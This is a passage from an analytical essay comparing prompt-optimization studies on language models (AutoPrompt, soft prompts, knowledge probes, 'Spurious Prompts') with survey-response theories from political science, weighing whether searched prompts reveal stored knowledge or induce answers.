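Another of their experiments gives better evidence of stored facts. They gave BERT a sentence stating a fact, such as that the actor Ryo Kase was born in Yokohama, and used an optimized prompt to ask for the birthplace. BERT answered 91 per cent of these questions correctly. Then they replaced each answer in the text with a random one, such as Yorkshire for Yokohama, searched for new prompts, and counted the replacements as correct. BERT's score fell to 56 per cent, while a 2017 system trained to extract relations from sentences scored about 58 per cent both times. A good part of BERT's original score must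 therefore have come from stored facts, since reading alone would have worked equally well on the false sentences.

*Give Me the Facts!* (Youssef, Koraş et al., 2023), a review of this research, concludes that it remains unclear whether optimized prompts score higher because they leak new knowledge into the model. Youssef and colleagues think it likely that the prompts either resemble the training text more closely or reflect which answers are common in the test. They also cite experiments in which optimized prompts got facts out of untrained networks.

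### Searches that keep the question's meaning

One way to protect the premise is to let the search change how a question is put but not what it asks. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models*, built a search on this principle. They sort facts into those a model gets right under every wording, under some wordings, and under none. The first two groups lie inside the model's "knowledge boundary". Nobody can try every wording, so for each fact they start from an ordinary question $Q$ and search for a prompt $X$ that minimizes

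$$\Phi(X) = L(X, A) + \lambda_1 R(X, Q) + \lambda_2\, \delta(X).$$

The first term is small when the model is likely to produce the right answer $A$. The second measures change in meaning by the distance between the model's internal representations of $X$ and $Q$. The third keeps the prompt's vectors close to those of real tokens. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ weight the last two terms. In each round, the search adjusts the vectors by gradient descent and replaces any vector that comes close enough to a real token with that token.

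Yin and colleagues tested LLaMA2, a 2023 model from Meta with 7 billion weights, on a set of facts with several ready-made paraphrases of each question. LLaMA2 got 34 per cent right under one paraphrase picked at random, 55 per cent under at least one paraphrase, and 71 per cent after a search for prompts that preserved the question's meaning. They then repeated the test with false answers as the target. AutoPrompt made LLaMA2 produce 88 per cent of these answers. The meaning-preserving search produced 3.4 per cent, hardly more than the 3.3 per cent that the ready-made paraphrases produced by accident.

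This is a strong reply to the objection that prompt search can make a model say anything, since that is very nearly true of AutoPrompt but not of a search that has to stay close to the original question. It is weaker evidence about subjects on which the model has stored nothing. When the search targets a false birthplace, it may have to overcome a true one stored in the weights, which could keep the success rate low. That obstacle would be absent if the model had stored no birthplace. Yin and colleagues also tried invented facts about biology and got none of the target answers. This helps, but ordinary questions got none of them either, so those answers may just be hard to elicit.

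Small hints are a bigger worry, because the search looks for a separate prompt for each fact and uses the right answer as its target. The Dante example avoided this circularity by scoring prompts on other people's birthplaces. Here the only safeguard is the penalty for changed meaning, and it doesn't catch every change. Three students compared 200 optimized prompts with the original questions and judged that 80 to 86 per cent kept the meaning, depending on the model. For LLaMA2, about one prompt in six changed it. The search added 16 points to the paraphrases' score, so if the altered prompts were mostly among the new successes, they could account for much of the gain.

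A small change to a prompt can hint at the answer, as one of the paper's examples shows. The original prompt was "Isatis tinctoria is a source of", and the answer is indigo. The search changed it to "Isatis tinctoria, a source of the natural dye". Yin and colleagues count this as giving the model room to reason. But indigo is probably the best-known natural dye, so a model that had never encountered the plant might well name it. Prompts written by people can also contain hints. Another question in the set asks for the host country of the Australian Capital Territory, which has the answer in its name.

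### Facts that models store but do not state

If models store more knowledge than their answers show, it should be possible to find the extra knowledge without optimizing a prompt. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested this in three open models with 7 to 9 billion weights. They asked about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a book or manufactured a vehicle, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. Then they measured how well different scores ranked right answers above wrong ones. Some scores used only the model's output probabilities. Another came from a probe, a simple classifier trained on other questions to predict from the model's internal state whether an answer is right.

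The probe ranked answers better in all twelve combinations of model and topic, by an average of 40 per cent relative to the best output-based score. The gap was 57 per cent for Google's Gemma and only 14 per cent for Meta's Llama. On 9 per cent of questions, the true answer did not appear in 1,000 attempts, yet the probe ranked it above every wrong answer once the researchers added it by hand. When the question was who makes the Volvo B58, the probe ranked the correct answer, "Volvo Buses", first, while Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76 per cent, apparently because BMW makes an engine called the B58.

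The first view predicts this kind of gap. But the probe chose from a list, and people too can often pick out a name they couldn't have produced, as Gibson and Caldeira found with Rehnquist. A true answer added by hand might also rank first because the probe scores all of the model's own guesses poorly. Gekhman and colleagues used only one wording per question, so the study can't show whether a better prompt would have led the model to give the answers.

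In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) varied the question, testing 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model usually got it right after reading the Wikipedia text that leads up to it, which averaged about 100 words and stopped before the answer. The model could do this either by finishing the sentence or by answering a question placed after the text. They counted a fact as known only if the model usually got all four ordinary questions about it right. Two asked about the fact in the order Wikipedia gives it (where did Oasis play their first gig?) and two in reverse (who played their first gig there?).

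GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them directly. Letting such models reason before answering recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, but at most 20 per cent of those they had not encoded. This is roughly what we would expect if reasoning helps a model reach facts it already has.

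The definitions exaggerate the gap, though, because a model counts as encoding a fact if it passes one test out of two, but as knowing it only if it passes four out of four. Suppose a model had a 90 per cent chance of passing each test on a given fact, independently, with no difference between reading Wikipedia and answering a bare question. It would encode 99 per cent of facts and know only 66 per cent. The errors aren't really independent, so this can't explain the whole gap, but it could explain much of it. Comparing facts on popular and obscure pages gives a firmer result. Gemini 3 Pro encoded nearly as many of the obscure facts (94.5 per cent against 99.5), but directly recalled only 63 per cent of those it had encoded, compared with 85 per cent for popular ones. Both groups faced the same tests, so the difference in strictness can't by itself produce that contrast.

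Calderon and colleagues also found that wording alone hardly mattered. None of their 104 statistical comparisons between questions close to Wikipedia's phrasing and more natural versions showed a significant difference. They compared overall performance, so rewording may still have corrected some answers and spoiled others. Even so, wording mattered far less than it did for BERT, where replacing "in" with "at" raised the score by 23 points. The surrounding text and the chance to reason seem to help recent models recall more facts than rephrasing does.

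Surrounding text can also contain clues to the answer. Calderon and colleagues used another model to exclude answers that a reader could guess from the passage. The remaining passages don't simply give the answers away, because the smallest Gemma 3 model, with 1 billion weights, failed to encode 85 per cent of the facts when given the same passages, while the version with 27 billion weights failed on only 23 per cent. The passages could still contain clues that only a stronger model can use, since a model that has stored more about Manchester's music scene is also more likely to guess correctly which band played where.

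## The view that optimized prompts supply the answers

In 1975, Achen blamed vague questions for people's changing answers, but Converse had already proposed a starker explanation in 1964. He argued that on any one issue, some people hold a fixed opinion and the rest answer as if tossing a coin. A single interview can't separate the two groups, because the random answers sound like opinions too. Prompt search has the same problem, because answers stored in the model look like answers supplied by the prompt.

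### Fixed opinions and coin tosses

Converse tested his model on three rounds of interviews, held in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Suppose, for example, that 20 people in 100 have a fixed opinion and the other 80 toss a coin each time. At the second interview, about 40 of the 80 will change sides and the rest will repeat their first answer by chance. That leaves 60 people who look consistent, only 20 of whom have an opinion. At the third interview, the people who changed sides should repeat their second answer half the time, while the 60 who look consistent should repeat it two-thirds of the time.

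Converse chose a question about the roles of government and private business in housing and electric power. His model predicted that second and third answers would have a correlation of 0 among people who had changed sides and 0.47 among those who hadn't. The actual correlations were 0.004 and 0.49. In *Nonattitudes*, a review of the debate, Smith (1981) reports that the model fitted the other questions less closely and that Robert Erikson later rejected a literal version of it. Smith thinks people range from having firm opinions to having none, with no sharp line between. *Static Stability and Evolving Constraint*, which uses repeated interviews from the 1970s, 1990s and 2010s, finds surprising stability in people's policy preferences.

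Converse's model is probably too simple for people, but it shows that a researcher can estimate how many answers are random without knowing which ones. A similar estimate is possible with language models. Converse also expected people who answered at random to keep doing so if the question were reworded. But the answers about the invented Public Affairs Act suggest otherwise, because they shifted when the question named a president or a party. People with no opinion may be the easiest to sway, and a prompt search pushes a model towards whichever answers score best.

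### What the training facts give away

Zhong and colleagues first built a better way to search for prompts for LAMA, the test of facts such as birthplaces and languages. Their soft prompts started from the vectors of the hand-written prompts. BERT got 48.6 per cent of the facts right with these soft prompts, compared with 42.2 per cent with AutoPrompt and 31.1 per cent with the hand-written prompts. On the version of LAMA that leaves out easily guessed names, the three scores were 38.4, 31.3 and 21.8 per cent.

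If the lower-bound argument held, BERT would store at least 48.6 per cent of these facts. But each prompt search had used hundreds of other facts about the same relation, so the prompts could have contained clues to the answers. Zhong and colleagues therefore measured how many test answers could be predicted from those training facts alone, without a language model.

Their simplest classifier always gives the commonest answer in the training facts. It scored 17.3 per cent, because LAMA's answers are very lopsided. For example, 72 per cent of the questions about continents have the answer "Antarctica", and 60 per cent of those about native languages have the answer "French". Another classifier, of a type known as naive Bayes, also uses the words in the subject's name. For relation $r$ and a name made of tokens $w_1, w_2, \dots$, it picks the answer

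$$\hat{o} = \arg\max_o \; P(o \mid r) \prod_i P(o \mid w_i),$$

with all the probabilities estimated by counting training facts. It scored 24.6 per cent overall and 62 per cent on manufacturers, where it had picked up that Chevrolet makes the Chevrolet Impala. It got 60 per cent of memberships right, largely because organizations with "football" in their names tend to belong to FIFA.

### Facts from an untrained network

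These classifiers show that the training facts contain clues to the test answers, but a prompt might be unable to carry them. To find out, Zhong and colleagues ran a random-weights control, repeating the search on a network with BERT's structure but random weights. Such a network stores no facts, so any success must come from the search. Soft prompts got 19.9 per cent of the answers right on a slightly smaller version of the test.

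An untrained network still converts its input into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Changing the numbers in the prompt changes those scores, so gradient descent can keep adjusting the prompt until "jazz" gets the highest score, whichever musician's name comes before it. Nearly all the right answers came from prompts that produced the same common answer for every name. The main exception was a relation about the languages people speak, where the network gave "English" for some names and "French" for others. It got 25 per cent right, and the most common answer accounted for only 7 points of that. Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether the answers depended on the names or were a random mix of the two languages.

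In a second control, they randomized only BERT's token vectors and kept the rest of the trained network. This removes the words' meanings but leaves a network that is easier to steer than a fully random one. Soft prompts now got 46 per cent of memberships right, and the most common answer accounted for only 2 of those points. So a soft prompt can encode more than one common answer, as well as rules that link names to answers.

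AutoPrompt got no correct answers from the fully random network. This doesn't rule out that its prompts supplied answers on the real BERT, where the search could use word associations the model had learned. For six relations, it found a prompt that produced the most common answer more than 95 per cent of the time. Its prompt for the public office a person held included "explorers voting municipal" and "consecrated", and BERT completed it with "bishop" for every name. The search wasn't allowed to put correct answers in the prompt, but it could still choose a word like "consecrated" that strongly suggests one.

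The results for individual relations show how much this matters. All figures are percentages of facts right.

| Relation | Hand-written prompt, BERT | AutoPrompt, BERT | Soft prompt, BERT | Soft prompt, untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musical genre | 0.8 | 55.3 | 63.6 | 55.3 |
| Sporting position | 0.5 | 41.7 | 44.0 | 41.7 |
| Continent | 25.4 | 78.6 | 86.3 | 72.3 |
| Neighbouring places | 13.7 | 19.2 | 22.2 | 0.0 |
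| Place of birth | 21.1 | 19.5 | 20.6 | 0.3 |
| Capital city | 62.1 | 59.7 | 61.3 | 0.0 |

The biggest gains in the table are all on relations where one answer dominates. An untrained network matches AutoPrompt's score on musical genres, one of AutoPrompt's most impressive gains, by answering "jazz" every time. For birthplaces, the relation in the Dante example, giving the most common answer hardly helps, and neither search beat the hand-written prompt.

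### Guessable facts and the rest

On the smaller version of the test, soft prompts scored 50.8 per cent with BERT and 19.9 per cent with the untrained network. The difference is 30.9 points, almost exactly the score of the hand-written prompts. Subtracting the control in this way assumes that BERT had stored none of the facts the untrained network got right, but BERT may well have stored some of them, such as which musicians played jazz.

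Zhong and colleagues instead sorted the facts into easy and hard. They called a fact easy if any of three systems trained only on the search's training facts could predict it, and hard otherwise. The systems were the naive Bayes classifier, a BERT network that started with all its weights random, and another that started with only its token vectors random. Training could adjust all the weights in both networks, so they could learn patterns that a prompt might miss. The percentages below are averages over the 41 relations.

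| Prompts | Easy facts (10,546) | Hard facts (23,493) |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 41.5% | 24.3% |
| Jiang and colleagues' best single prompts | 47.0% | 25.6% |
| AutoPrompt | 68.2% | 26.7% |
| Soft prompts | 75.6% | 33.0% |

Multiplying out the results for each relation shows that easy facts account for about four-fifths of AutoPrompt's gain over the hand-written prompts and about two-thirds of the soft prompts' gain. But the soft prompts also got roughly 2,000 more hard facts right than the hand-written prompts did, and the classifiers do not explain that difference.

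Separating easy facts from hard ones also changes how some of the earlier evidence looks. Jiang and colleagues' "plays at" prompt for sporting positions got 57 per cent of the easy facts right but only 0.2 per cent of the hard ones, so almost all of its gain over "plays in" was on guessable facts. Another of their prompts shows how this can happen. Adding the word "a" after "has the position of" made BERT answer "bishop" for 51 per cent of people instead of 10 per cent, when the true share was 27 per cent. Their "who converted to" prompt for religion, however, got 36 per cent of the hard facts right, compared with 1 per cent for the hand-written prompt.

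Some of the gain on hard facts comes from fixing a bad prompt. The hand-written prompt for citizenship was "... is ... citizen", but the answer key contained country names. BERT filled the gap with words like "Danish", which fit the prompt, and scored zero. AutoPrompt got 43 per cent of the hard citizenship facts right, and this relation accounts for about two-fifths of its net gain on hard facts. This is straightforward elicitation, though a person could have fixed the prompt without any search.

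Zhong and colleagues warn that methods they didn't try may still be able to guess some of the hard facts. The opposite error is also possible, because BERT may have stored many of the easy ones. Individual mistakes are sometimes more informative than the totals. When asked which continent Snowdon is on, BERT answered "Wales" with the hand-written prompt, "Europe" with Jiang and colleagues' prompt, and "Antarctica" with both AutoPrompt and the soft prompt. In this case the search replaced a sensible answer with the most common one in the training facts.

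### Prompts that match the answer key

In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) measured what a prompt contributes without a subject. They blanked out both the subject and the answer, leaving "... was born in ...", and recorded the probability that the larger BERT gave to each possible answer. They then compared these default answers with the answer key using KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical.

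Higher-scoring prompts had defaults closer to the answer key. The hand-written prompts scored 30.4 per cent at a distance of 12.3, Jiang and colleagues' prompts scored 39.5 per cent at 10.4, and AutoPrompt scored 40.4 per cent at 10.3. In one case, the highest-scoring wording for finding out where people worked was "was born in", although it is plainly a worse way to ask about someone's workplace than "used to work in". "Was born in" scored 40 per cent, while "used to work in" scored 11 per cent, and the defaults for "was born in" were far closer to the answer key.

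Cao and colleagues also built a test with the same 41 relations in which every answer to a relation occurs equally often. The five most common answers cover 48 per cent of the facts on average in LAMA, but only 8 per cent in the new test. The distribution of BERT's answers hardly changed. Its five most common answers made up 58 per cent of the total on LAMA and 52 per cent on the new test. Its accuracy under the hand-written prompts fell from 30.4 to 16.5 per cent.

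They conclude that a "better" prompt is simply one that fits the answer distribution better, and that earlier scores measured this fit instead of the model's knowledge. I think that goes too far. If a prompt elicits the wrong kind of answer, its default answers will be distributed very differently from the correct ones, so repairing it improves both the fit and the accuracy. For citizenship, "... is ... citizen" scored zero at a distance of 24.7, and "... returned to ..." scored 44 per cent at 6.3. The gain could come from eliciting a country instead of an adjective, from favouring common countries, or from both. Accuracy may also have fallen on the new test partly because rarer answers belong to more obscure subjects. Always giving the same answer would score less than 2 per cent on that test, so BERT, which scored 16.5 per cent, must be using something about the individual subjects, whether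 stored facts or clues in their names.

### Prompts about something else entirely

All these searches could put clues about the task into the prompt. Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Prompts*, tried to forbid that. Their search works as follows:

1. Qwen3.5-27B, an Alibaba model with 27 billion weights, writes 24 candidate prompts. Its instructions are to make them unrelated to the task, while still requiring an answer to the user's question.
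2. A filter rejects any prompt that contains a forbidden word. For arithmetic problems the list includes "number", "equation" and "calculate".
3. The target model answers training questions under each surviving prompt. Each round uses mostly new questions, plus a sample of old ones, so that prompts have to keep working.
4. The five best prompts go back to Qwen3.5-27B, which writes 24 variations. After three rounds of this, validation questions pick the winner, and held-out questions test it.

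One winning prompt for arithmetic casts the model as an archivist who burns each question in a brazier until a single symbol survives. The table gives average accuracy over seven benchmarks in mathematics, science, medicine and story reasoning. The first column of figures shows the accuracy of the best of seven standard prompts, such as an instruction to think step by step. PromptWizard searches for prompts and may write about the task in them.

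| Target model | Best standard prompt | PromptWizard | Unrelated prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 0.8 billion weights | 43.8% | 39.6% | 42.7% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 37.9% | 34.1% | 37.7% |
| OLMo 3, 7 billion | 49.4% | 58.1% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3.5, 27 billion | 60.1% | 68.0% | 73.2% |

The unrelated prompts did no better than the best standard prompt on the two small models, but they added 8 and 13 points on the two larger models.

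It is hard to see how such a prompt could supply the answers. Suppose a prompt always produces the same answer $y$. Its score can't exceed the share of questions to which $y$ is right:

$$\text{score} \le \max_y \, \frac{\#\{\text{questions with answer } y\}}{\#\{\text{questions}\}}.$$

For musical genres in LAMA, that ceiling is 55 per cent, which completely explains AutoPrompt's result. For school arithmetic it is very low, because the answers vary widely. Qwen3.5-27B solved 92 per cent of the arithmetic problems correctly under the brazier prompt. The problems supplied the numbers, but the ability to work with them can only have come from the weights. A prompt can contain more than one answer, depending on its length and form, but this one is a story about burning scrolls and contains no method for solving word problems. By the definitions used here, it elicited the model's answers.

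The model may have done worse under the other prompts because its replies were cut short. Batorski and colleagues limited every reply to 256 tokens, and a reply that reached the limit before stating its answer counted as wrong. Standard prompts that ask for a plan or a discussion of general principles encourage long replies. Under one of these prompts, Qwen3.5-27B scored only 54 per cent on school arithmetic, which is surprisingly low for such a strong model. Many of the unrelated prompts call for brevity. The best single prompt for that model across all seven benchmarks told it to discard introductions, explanations and conclusions.

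In another experiment that supports the same conclusion, they had the generator write prompts made mostly of meaningless strings, with a little English left in. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Qwen3.5-27B scored 55 per cent under these prompts and 54 per cent under the readable stories, compared with 41 per cent under the best standard prompt. The gains evidently didn't depend on the story. The English in one of the gibberish prompts included "No extra text" and "Do not write more". Short replies that reach a final answer would explain the gains without any influence from the stories' lighthouses and sealed vaults. Batorski and colleagues also think that structural constraints alone can produce such changes, though they don't discuss the token limit.

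Brevity may not be the whole explanation. On murder mysteries, the smallest Qwen model did little better than chance when the prompt specified only the format of the final line, and improved when the prompt also specified a role, a duty and a tone of voice. But scores on this benchmark move in steps of 2 points, which implies 50 test questions, so a 10-point gain is only five more correct answers.

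The prompts mostly failed to transfer to other models or tasks. A prompt found for OLMo on arithmetic scored 90 per cent on OLMo but 38 per cent on the smallest Qwen model, which reached 53 per cent with its own prompt. Scores could fall further when a prompt was used on a different task. A prompt found for medical questions cut OLMo's arithmetic score to 14 per cent and the smallest Qwen model's to 0.1 per cent. One likely reason is that the medical questions are multiple-choice, so the prompt asks for a letter instead of a number. When Batorski and colleagues searched on all seven benchmarks at once, the resulting prompt did as well as the specialized ones on Qwen3.5-27B, though worse on OLMo and Llama. So the failure to transfer comes partly from answer formats and partly from quirks of the individual models.

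### Orders in disguise

Batorski and colleagues also replaced the reward for right answers with rewards for choosing option A, choosing a wrong answer, or giving an even, prime or single-digit answer to an arithmetic problem. They compared the winning prompts with direct orders such as "Always pick the first answer". The table gives the percentage of replies that met each target.

| Target | OLMo 3, direct order | OLMo 3, searched prompt | Qwen3.5-27B, direct order | Qwen3.5-27B, searched prompt |
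|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A, OpenBookQA | 24.4 | 73.7 | 89.9 | 99.9 |
| A wrong answer, OpenBookQA | 86.6 | 46.4 | 92.0 | 81.0 |
| An even number | 77.9 | 72.6 | 89.5 | 68.9 |
| A prime number | 16.9 | 14.8 | 65.7 | 15.4 |
| A number below 10 | 40.5 | 35.2 | 78.0 | 18.3 |

OpenBookQA is a set of school science questions with four options. When ordered directly to choose option A, OLMo did so 24.4 per cent of the time, about what you'd expect if it ignored the order. The searched prompt tripled that rate. The model could not have stored option A as its answer to most of these questions, so the prompt induced the choice. This is easy for a prompt to do because the same letter meets the target on every question.

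These prompts are also more closely related to the target than the study's title implies. The generator was given the goal, option A, and instructed to hint at it without stating it. One resulting prompt describes a cave in which only the first breath leaves a cloud, adds that "the first one is the only presence felt", and asks for the letter of the first breath. It is a riddle that instructs the model to pick the first option. When the generator wrote gibberish instead, Qwen3.5-27B's rate of choosing option A on GPQA fell from 99.7 to 57 per cent. So the prompt's meaning affected how often the model chose A, though it had not affected accuracy.

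The disguise worked badly for numbers. One prompt for primes describes a result that can't be "arranged in rows or split into smaller pieces", which is a fair description of a prime number if the reader already knows the subject. All four target models gave primes 14 to 15 per cent of the time under the searched prompts. Four such different models are unlikely to have responded equally weakly to the same sort of hint. More probably, the hint had no effect, and the models solved the problems as usual, with about one in seven answers happening to be prime. Qwen3.5-27B followed the plain instruction two-thirds of the time, so the disguise was the obstacle. Batorski and colleagues attribute the failures to the difficulty of encoding complex behaviour without stating it.

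The prompt induced Qwen3.5-27B to choose wrong answers, but the model needed its stored knowledge to do so reliably. Blind guessing among four options is wrong 75 per cent of the time. The model was wrong 81 per cent of the time under the searched prompt and 92 per cent under the direct order. To be wrong that often, it must have used knowledge of the right answers to avoid them. On GPQA, where it knows fewer of the answers, neither prompt raised its error rate above 75 per cent.

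### Why unreadable prompts work

Many optimized prompts are too garbled for anyone to check for hints by reading them. Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, studied such prompts in 17 open models with up to 3 billion weights, and in a small model they trained on children's stories. For each ordinary prompt $p^*$ they had the model write $n$ continuations, $d_1$ to $d_n$, and searched for a string of tokens $p$ that made the same continuations likely. The search minimizes

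$$d(p^*, p) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[ \log P(d_i \mid p^*) - \log P(d_i \mid p) \right],$$

which is zero when the two prompts make the continuations equally likely on average. For the sentence "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass", the search found a string that begins "Bee Squeak Dickie paw Angeles" and ends with "dancers" and a full stop.

They then deleted one token at a time and measured how much the output changed. Usually one token mattered far more than the others. In the "Bee Squeak" prompt, the final full stop had an influence score of 16.2, compared with 2.8 for "Bee" and 0.7 for "dancers". Ordinary prompts showed the same pattern, with punctuation and nouns having the most influence. An unreadable prompt therefore tends to be a few influential tokens surrounded by filler, and some of the influential tokens are readable. For example, the prompt that replaced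 a request to make up a web address for a book recommendation site contained "books" and "URL". The AutoPrompt string that produced "bishop" contained "consecrated", which may work in the same way.

The unreadable prompts also used tokens that were rarer in the training text than those in ordinary prompts. Melamed and colleagues suggest that rare tokens may give the search a stronger signal because the model has had less training on them. This doesn't fit well with one of Youssef and colleagues' explanations for why optimized prompts succeed, which is that they resemble the training text more closely. Both could still be right, since Youssef and colleagues were discussing prompts for retrieving facts, and many of those prompts are ordinary English.

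A simple classifier could tell the two kinds of prompt apart from a small number of the model's internal values, although it did little better than chance at separating two sets of ordinary prompts. In models trained to follow instructions, the internal values for paired prompts were similar in the early layers, less similar in the middle ones, and sharply more similar again in the last few. Melamed and colleagues expected the unreadable prompts to depend more heavily on the values that distinguished them, but setting those values to zero harmed both kinds of prompt about equally in most layers. They also cite earlier experiments in which AutoPrompt's prompts were very sensitive to changes in word order and to missing tokens.

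An unusual path through the network is therefore weak evidence that a prompt supplied the answer. These strings took such a path, even though the search had chosen them to reproduce what the model already wrote after an ordinary sentence.

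## The view that answers are formed when the question is asked

Some answers may be formed only when the question is asked, rather than drawn out of the weights or written into the prompt by a search. In May 1987 an American teacher told a survey interviewer that the government should spend more, because schools were in crisis. A month later the same teacher wanted spending cut, because government had grown too big, and did not mention schools. Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, use this case to argue that most people make up an answer from whichever of their partly conflicting ideas come to mind, rather than reporting a ready-made opinion.

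### A stock of considerations

A consideration is any reason or association that could push a respondent towards one answer, such as a memory of Pentagon waste when the question is about defence spending. Zaller and Feldman's theory has three axioms:

1. Most people hold opposing considerations on most issues.
2. They answer by averaging the considerations that come to mind at that moment.
3. Chance decides which ones come to mind, but those a person has thought about recently are somewhat more likely to.

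Suppose a person holds ten considerations about a tax on inheritance, six for and four against. Three come to mind, every set of three is equally likely, and the person sides with the majority. Of the 120 possible sets, 20 contain three "for" considerations and 60 contain two, so

$$P(\text{for}) = \frac{\binom{6}{3} + \binom{6}{2}\binom{4}{1}}{\binom{10}{3}} = \frac{20 + 60}{120} = \frac{2}{3}.$$

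If an interviewer asks again later and the person draws a new set of three, the two answers will differ with probability 2 × 2/3 × 1/3, or 44 per cent, even though nobody has persuaded the person of anything in between.

If the question mentions family farms, one "against" consideration always comes to mind. The other two come from the remaining nine, and the person says "for" only if both are "for", which happens in 15 of 36 cases, or 42 per cent. If the wording instead guarantees one "for" consideration, the figure rises to 83 per cent. A split-ballot experiment on many such people would show a gap of 42 points, slightly more than Hyman and Sheatsley found for Communist reporters, even though both halves of the sample held identical considerations. The table gives the results for other stocks of considerations.

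| Considerations for and against | Says "for", neutral wording | Says "for", wording recalls one "for" | Says "for", wording recalls one "against" | Two neutral answers differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 50% | 72% | 28% | 50% |
| 6 and 4 | 67% | 83% | 42% | 44% |
| 8 and 2 | 93% | 97% | 78% | 12% |
| 9 and 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

In each row, the stock and the share of "for" answers over many interviews with the same wording stay the same, while individual answers vary. This gives another explanation for the stable opinions that Achen and others found by correcting for error or averaging many answers. The average settles on a tendency that comes from the stock, so it can be stable even if the person has no stored answer.

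A prompt search could influence the answer much more than one mention of family farms. If it found a wording that always made the person with six considerations "for" and four "against" recall two of the "against" ones, that person would say "against" every time. A search for the contrary answer could make the same person say "for" every time. Each answer would depend on both the stored considerations and the pressure of the wording, so the wording would both elicit and induce it, and the answer would be both revealed and manufactured.

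### What the interviews showed

In surveys from 1980, interviewers asked people the same questions twice, six months apart. Only about half gave the same answer both times, and chance alone would have produced matching answers about 30 per cent of the time.

To find out what people were thinking, Zaller and Feldman used a survey of 457 people in May 1987, 360 of whom were interviewed again in June. It covered guaranteed jobs, government services and aid to black Americans. Half the sample answered each question and then told the interviewer what had gone through their minds. The other half had to "stop and think" by talking about the question's key phrases before answering. Coders marked which side each remark favoured.

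Over the two interviews, between 36 and 48 per cent of people who explained their answers afterwards showed some sign of conflict, depending on the issue, as did about three-quarters of those who talked about the issue before answering. People's remarks also correlated with their answers, at 0.67 to 0.83 when they explained an answer they had just given and 0.31 to 0.57 when the remarks came first. Zaller and Feldman attribute most of this difference to coding errors, but people who have just picked a side may also defend it in their remarks, so the lower figures are the safer guide.

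The theory predicts that people with evenly balanced considerations will repeat their answer half the time, and that people whose considerations all point one way will always repeat it. Among people who explained their answers afterwards, 50 to 59 per cent of those with balanced remarks repeated their answer, as did 87 to 96 per cent of those with one-sided remarks. These figures are close to the prediction, but only 7 to 11 people per issue had balanced remarks. The test is also partly circular because it counts remarks from both interviews, so anyone who changed sides and then explained the new answer would appear to have mixed considerations. When Zaller and Feldman avoided this problem by counting remarks from only one interview, the balance of remarks hardly predicted who would change their answer. They conclude that people are often unaware of their own conflict, like the teacher, who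 sounded certain both times. That may be right, but this test gives the theory little independent support.

An experiment on question order by Roger Tourangeau and colleagues provides better support. The table above implies that people with mixed considerations should be the easiest to sway. Tourangeau's team found that earlier questions shifted answers by an average of 19 points among people who had mixed feelings about an issue and thought it important, but did not shift other people's answers.

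One prediction of this view failed. If people answer by averaging a sample of considerations, thinking longer should enlarge the sample and make their answers more stable. The person with six considerations on one side and four on the other would change answers 44 per cent of the time after recalling three, but only 28 per cent after recalling seven. So the people who had to stop and think should have been more consistent from May to June than those who answered straight away. Among the least politically informed, they were less consistent. The correlation between their May and June answers was 0.45 on jobs, compared with 0.68 for those who answered straight away, and 0.53 compared with 0.79 on aid to black Americans. The best informed showed no clear change in consistency, though their answers matched their general ideology about twice as closely when they stopped to think.

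The comparison was not quite fair, because people who answered straight away could say they had no interest in the question, which removed many people with weak views from that group. Among the least informed, 38 per cent of those who answered straight away gave no opinion, against 4 per cent of those who had to stop and think. However, Timothy Wilson and colleagues had found in separate experiments that asking people for their reasons made their stated attitudes less reliable. Zaller and Feldman suggest that such requests lead people to consider arguments more and feelings less, so they draw on a larger but lopsided sample of considerations. This explanation preserves the theory but weakens it, because extra thought can now make an answer either more or less stable.

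Zaller and Feldman had earlier reached a different conclusion from the same data. In *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response* (1987), they thought the evidence slightly favoured the view that people answer from a single dominant consideration rather than an average of several. They also found that answers were more stable than the remarks people made to explain them. On government services, the answers of people who explained themselves afterwards correlated at 0.58 across the two interviews, while their remarks correlated at 0.35. Coding errors could make the remarks look less stable than they were. Some people may also remember a verdict and forget the reasons for it, as the psychologists Reid Hastie and Bernadette Park argued. Zaller and Feldman accepted in their 1992 paper that a full theory will need to include some of this, and Zaller later conceded that the model in his own 1992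 book overlooks some "harder-to-shape attitudes".

### Answers that are not reports

In Zaller's model, respondents average what comes to mind, which is still a way of reporting where they stand. Neblo, Minozzi and Green objected in *How We Do Things with Surveys* (2025) that people answer questions for other purposes too. They compare the model to an arcade game in which a claw pulls prizes from a jumble. Unlike the machine, which only reacts to the player, respondents have aims of their own. They therefore treat an answer as a speech act, drawing on the philosopher J. L. Austin's idea that people use words to do things, such as promise or greet, as well as to describe the world.

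Some of these acts express loyalty. After Republican leaders criticized postal voting in 2020, some Republicans said in a survey that they had voted in person when official records showed they had voted by post. Other people tease the researcher by claiming absurd beliefs, sometimes because they think a ridiculous question deserves a ridiculous answer. This makes conspiracy theories look more popular than they are.

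Researchers disagree about why people answer factual questions in ways that suit their party. People may know the truth and cheer for their side anyway, or they may have no stored answer and sincerely work one out from whatever the question brings to mind, which is often their party. *How We Do Things with Surveys* treats both as real political behaviour, but only the cheerleader holds a belief that differs from the answer given. Paying for accuracy might bring out that belief, whereas paying someone with no stored answer would only lead to a different guess. So an answer formed on the spot does not show that the person had no stored belief to report.

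One objection is that most people answer quickly and without strategy. The paper replies that speech acts do not have to be deliberate, since people say hello without planning to, and that misreporting follows patterns. For example, people with degrees are more likely to vote, and also more likely to say they voted when they did not. The paper recommends asking separately what people believe, what they would defend in public and what they think most people like them believe. If the answers differ, the researcher at least learns that a single question would have mixed them up.

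### Roles that a prompt selects

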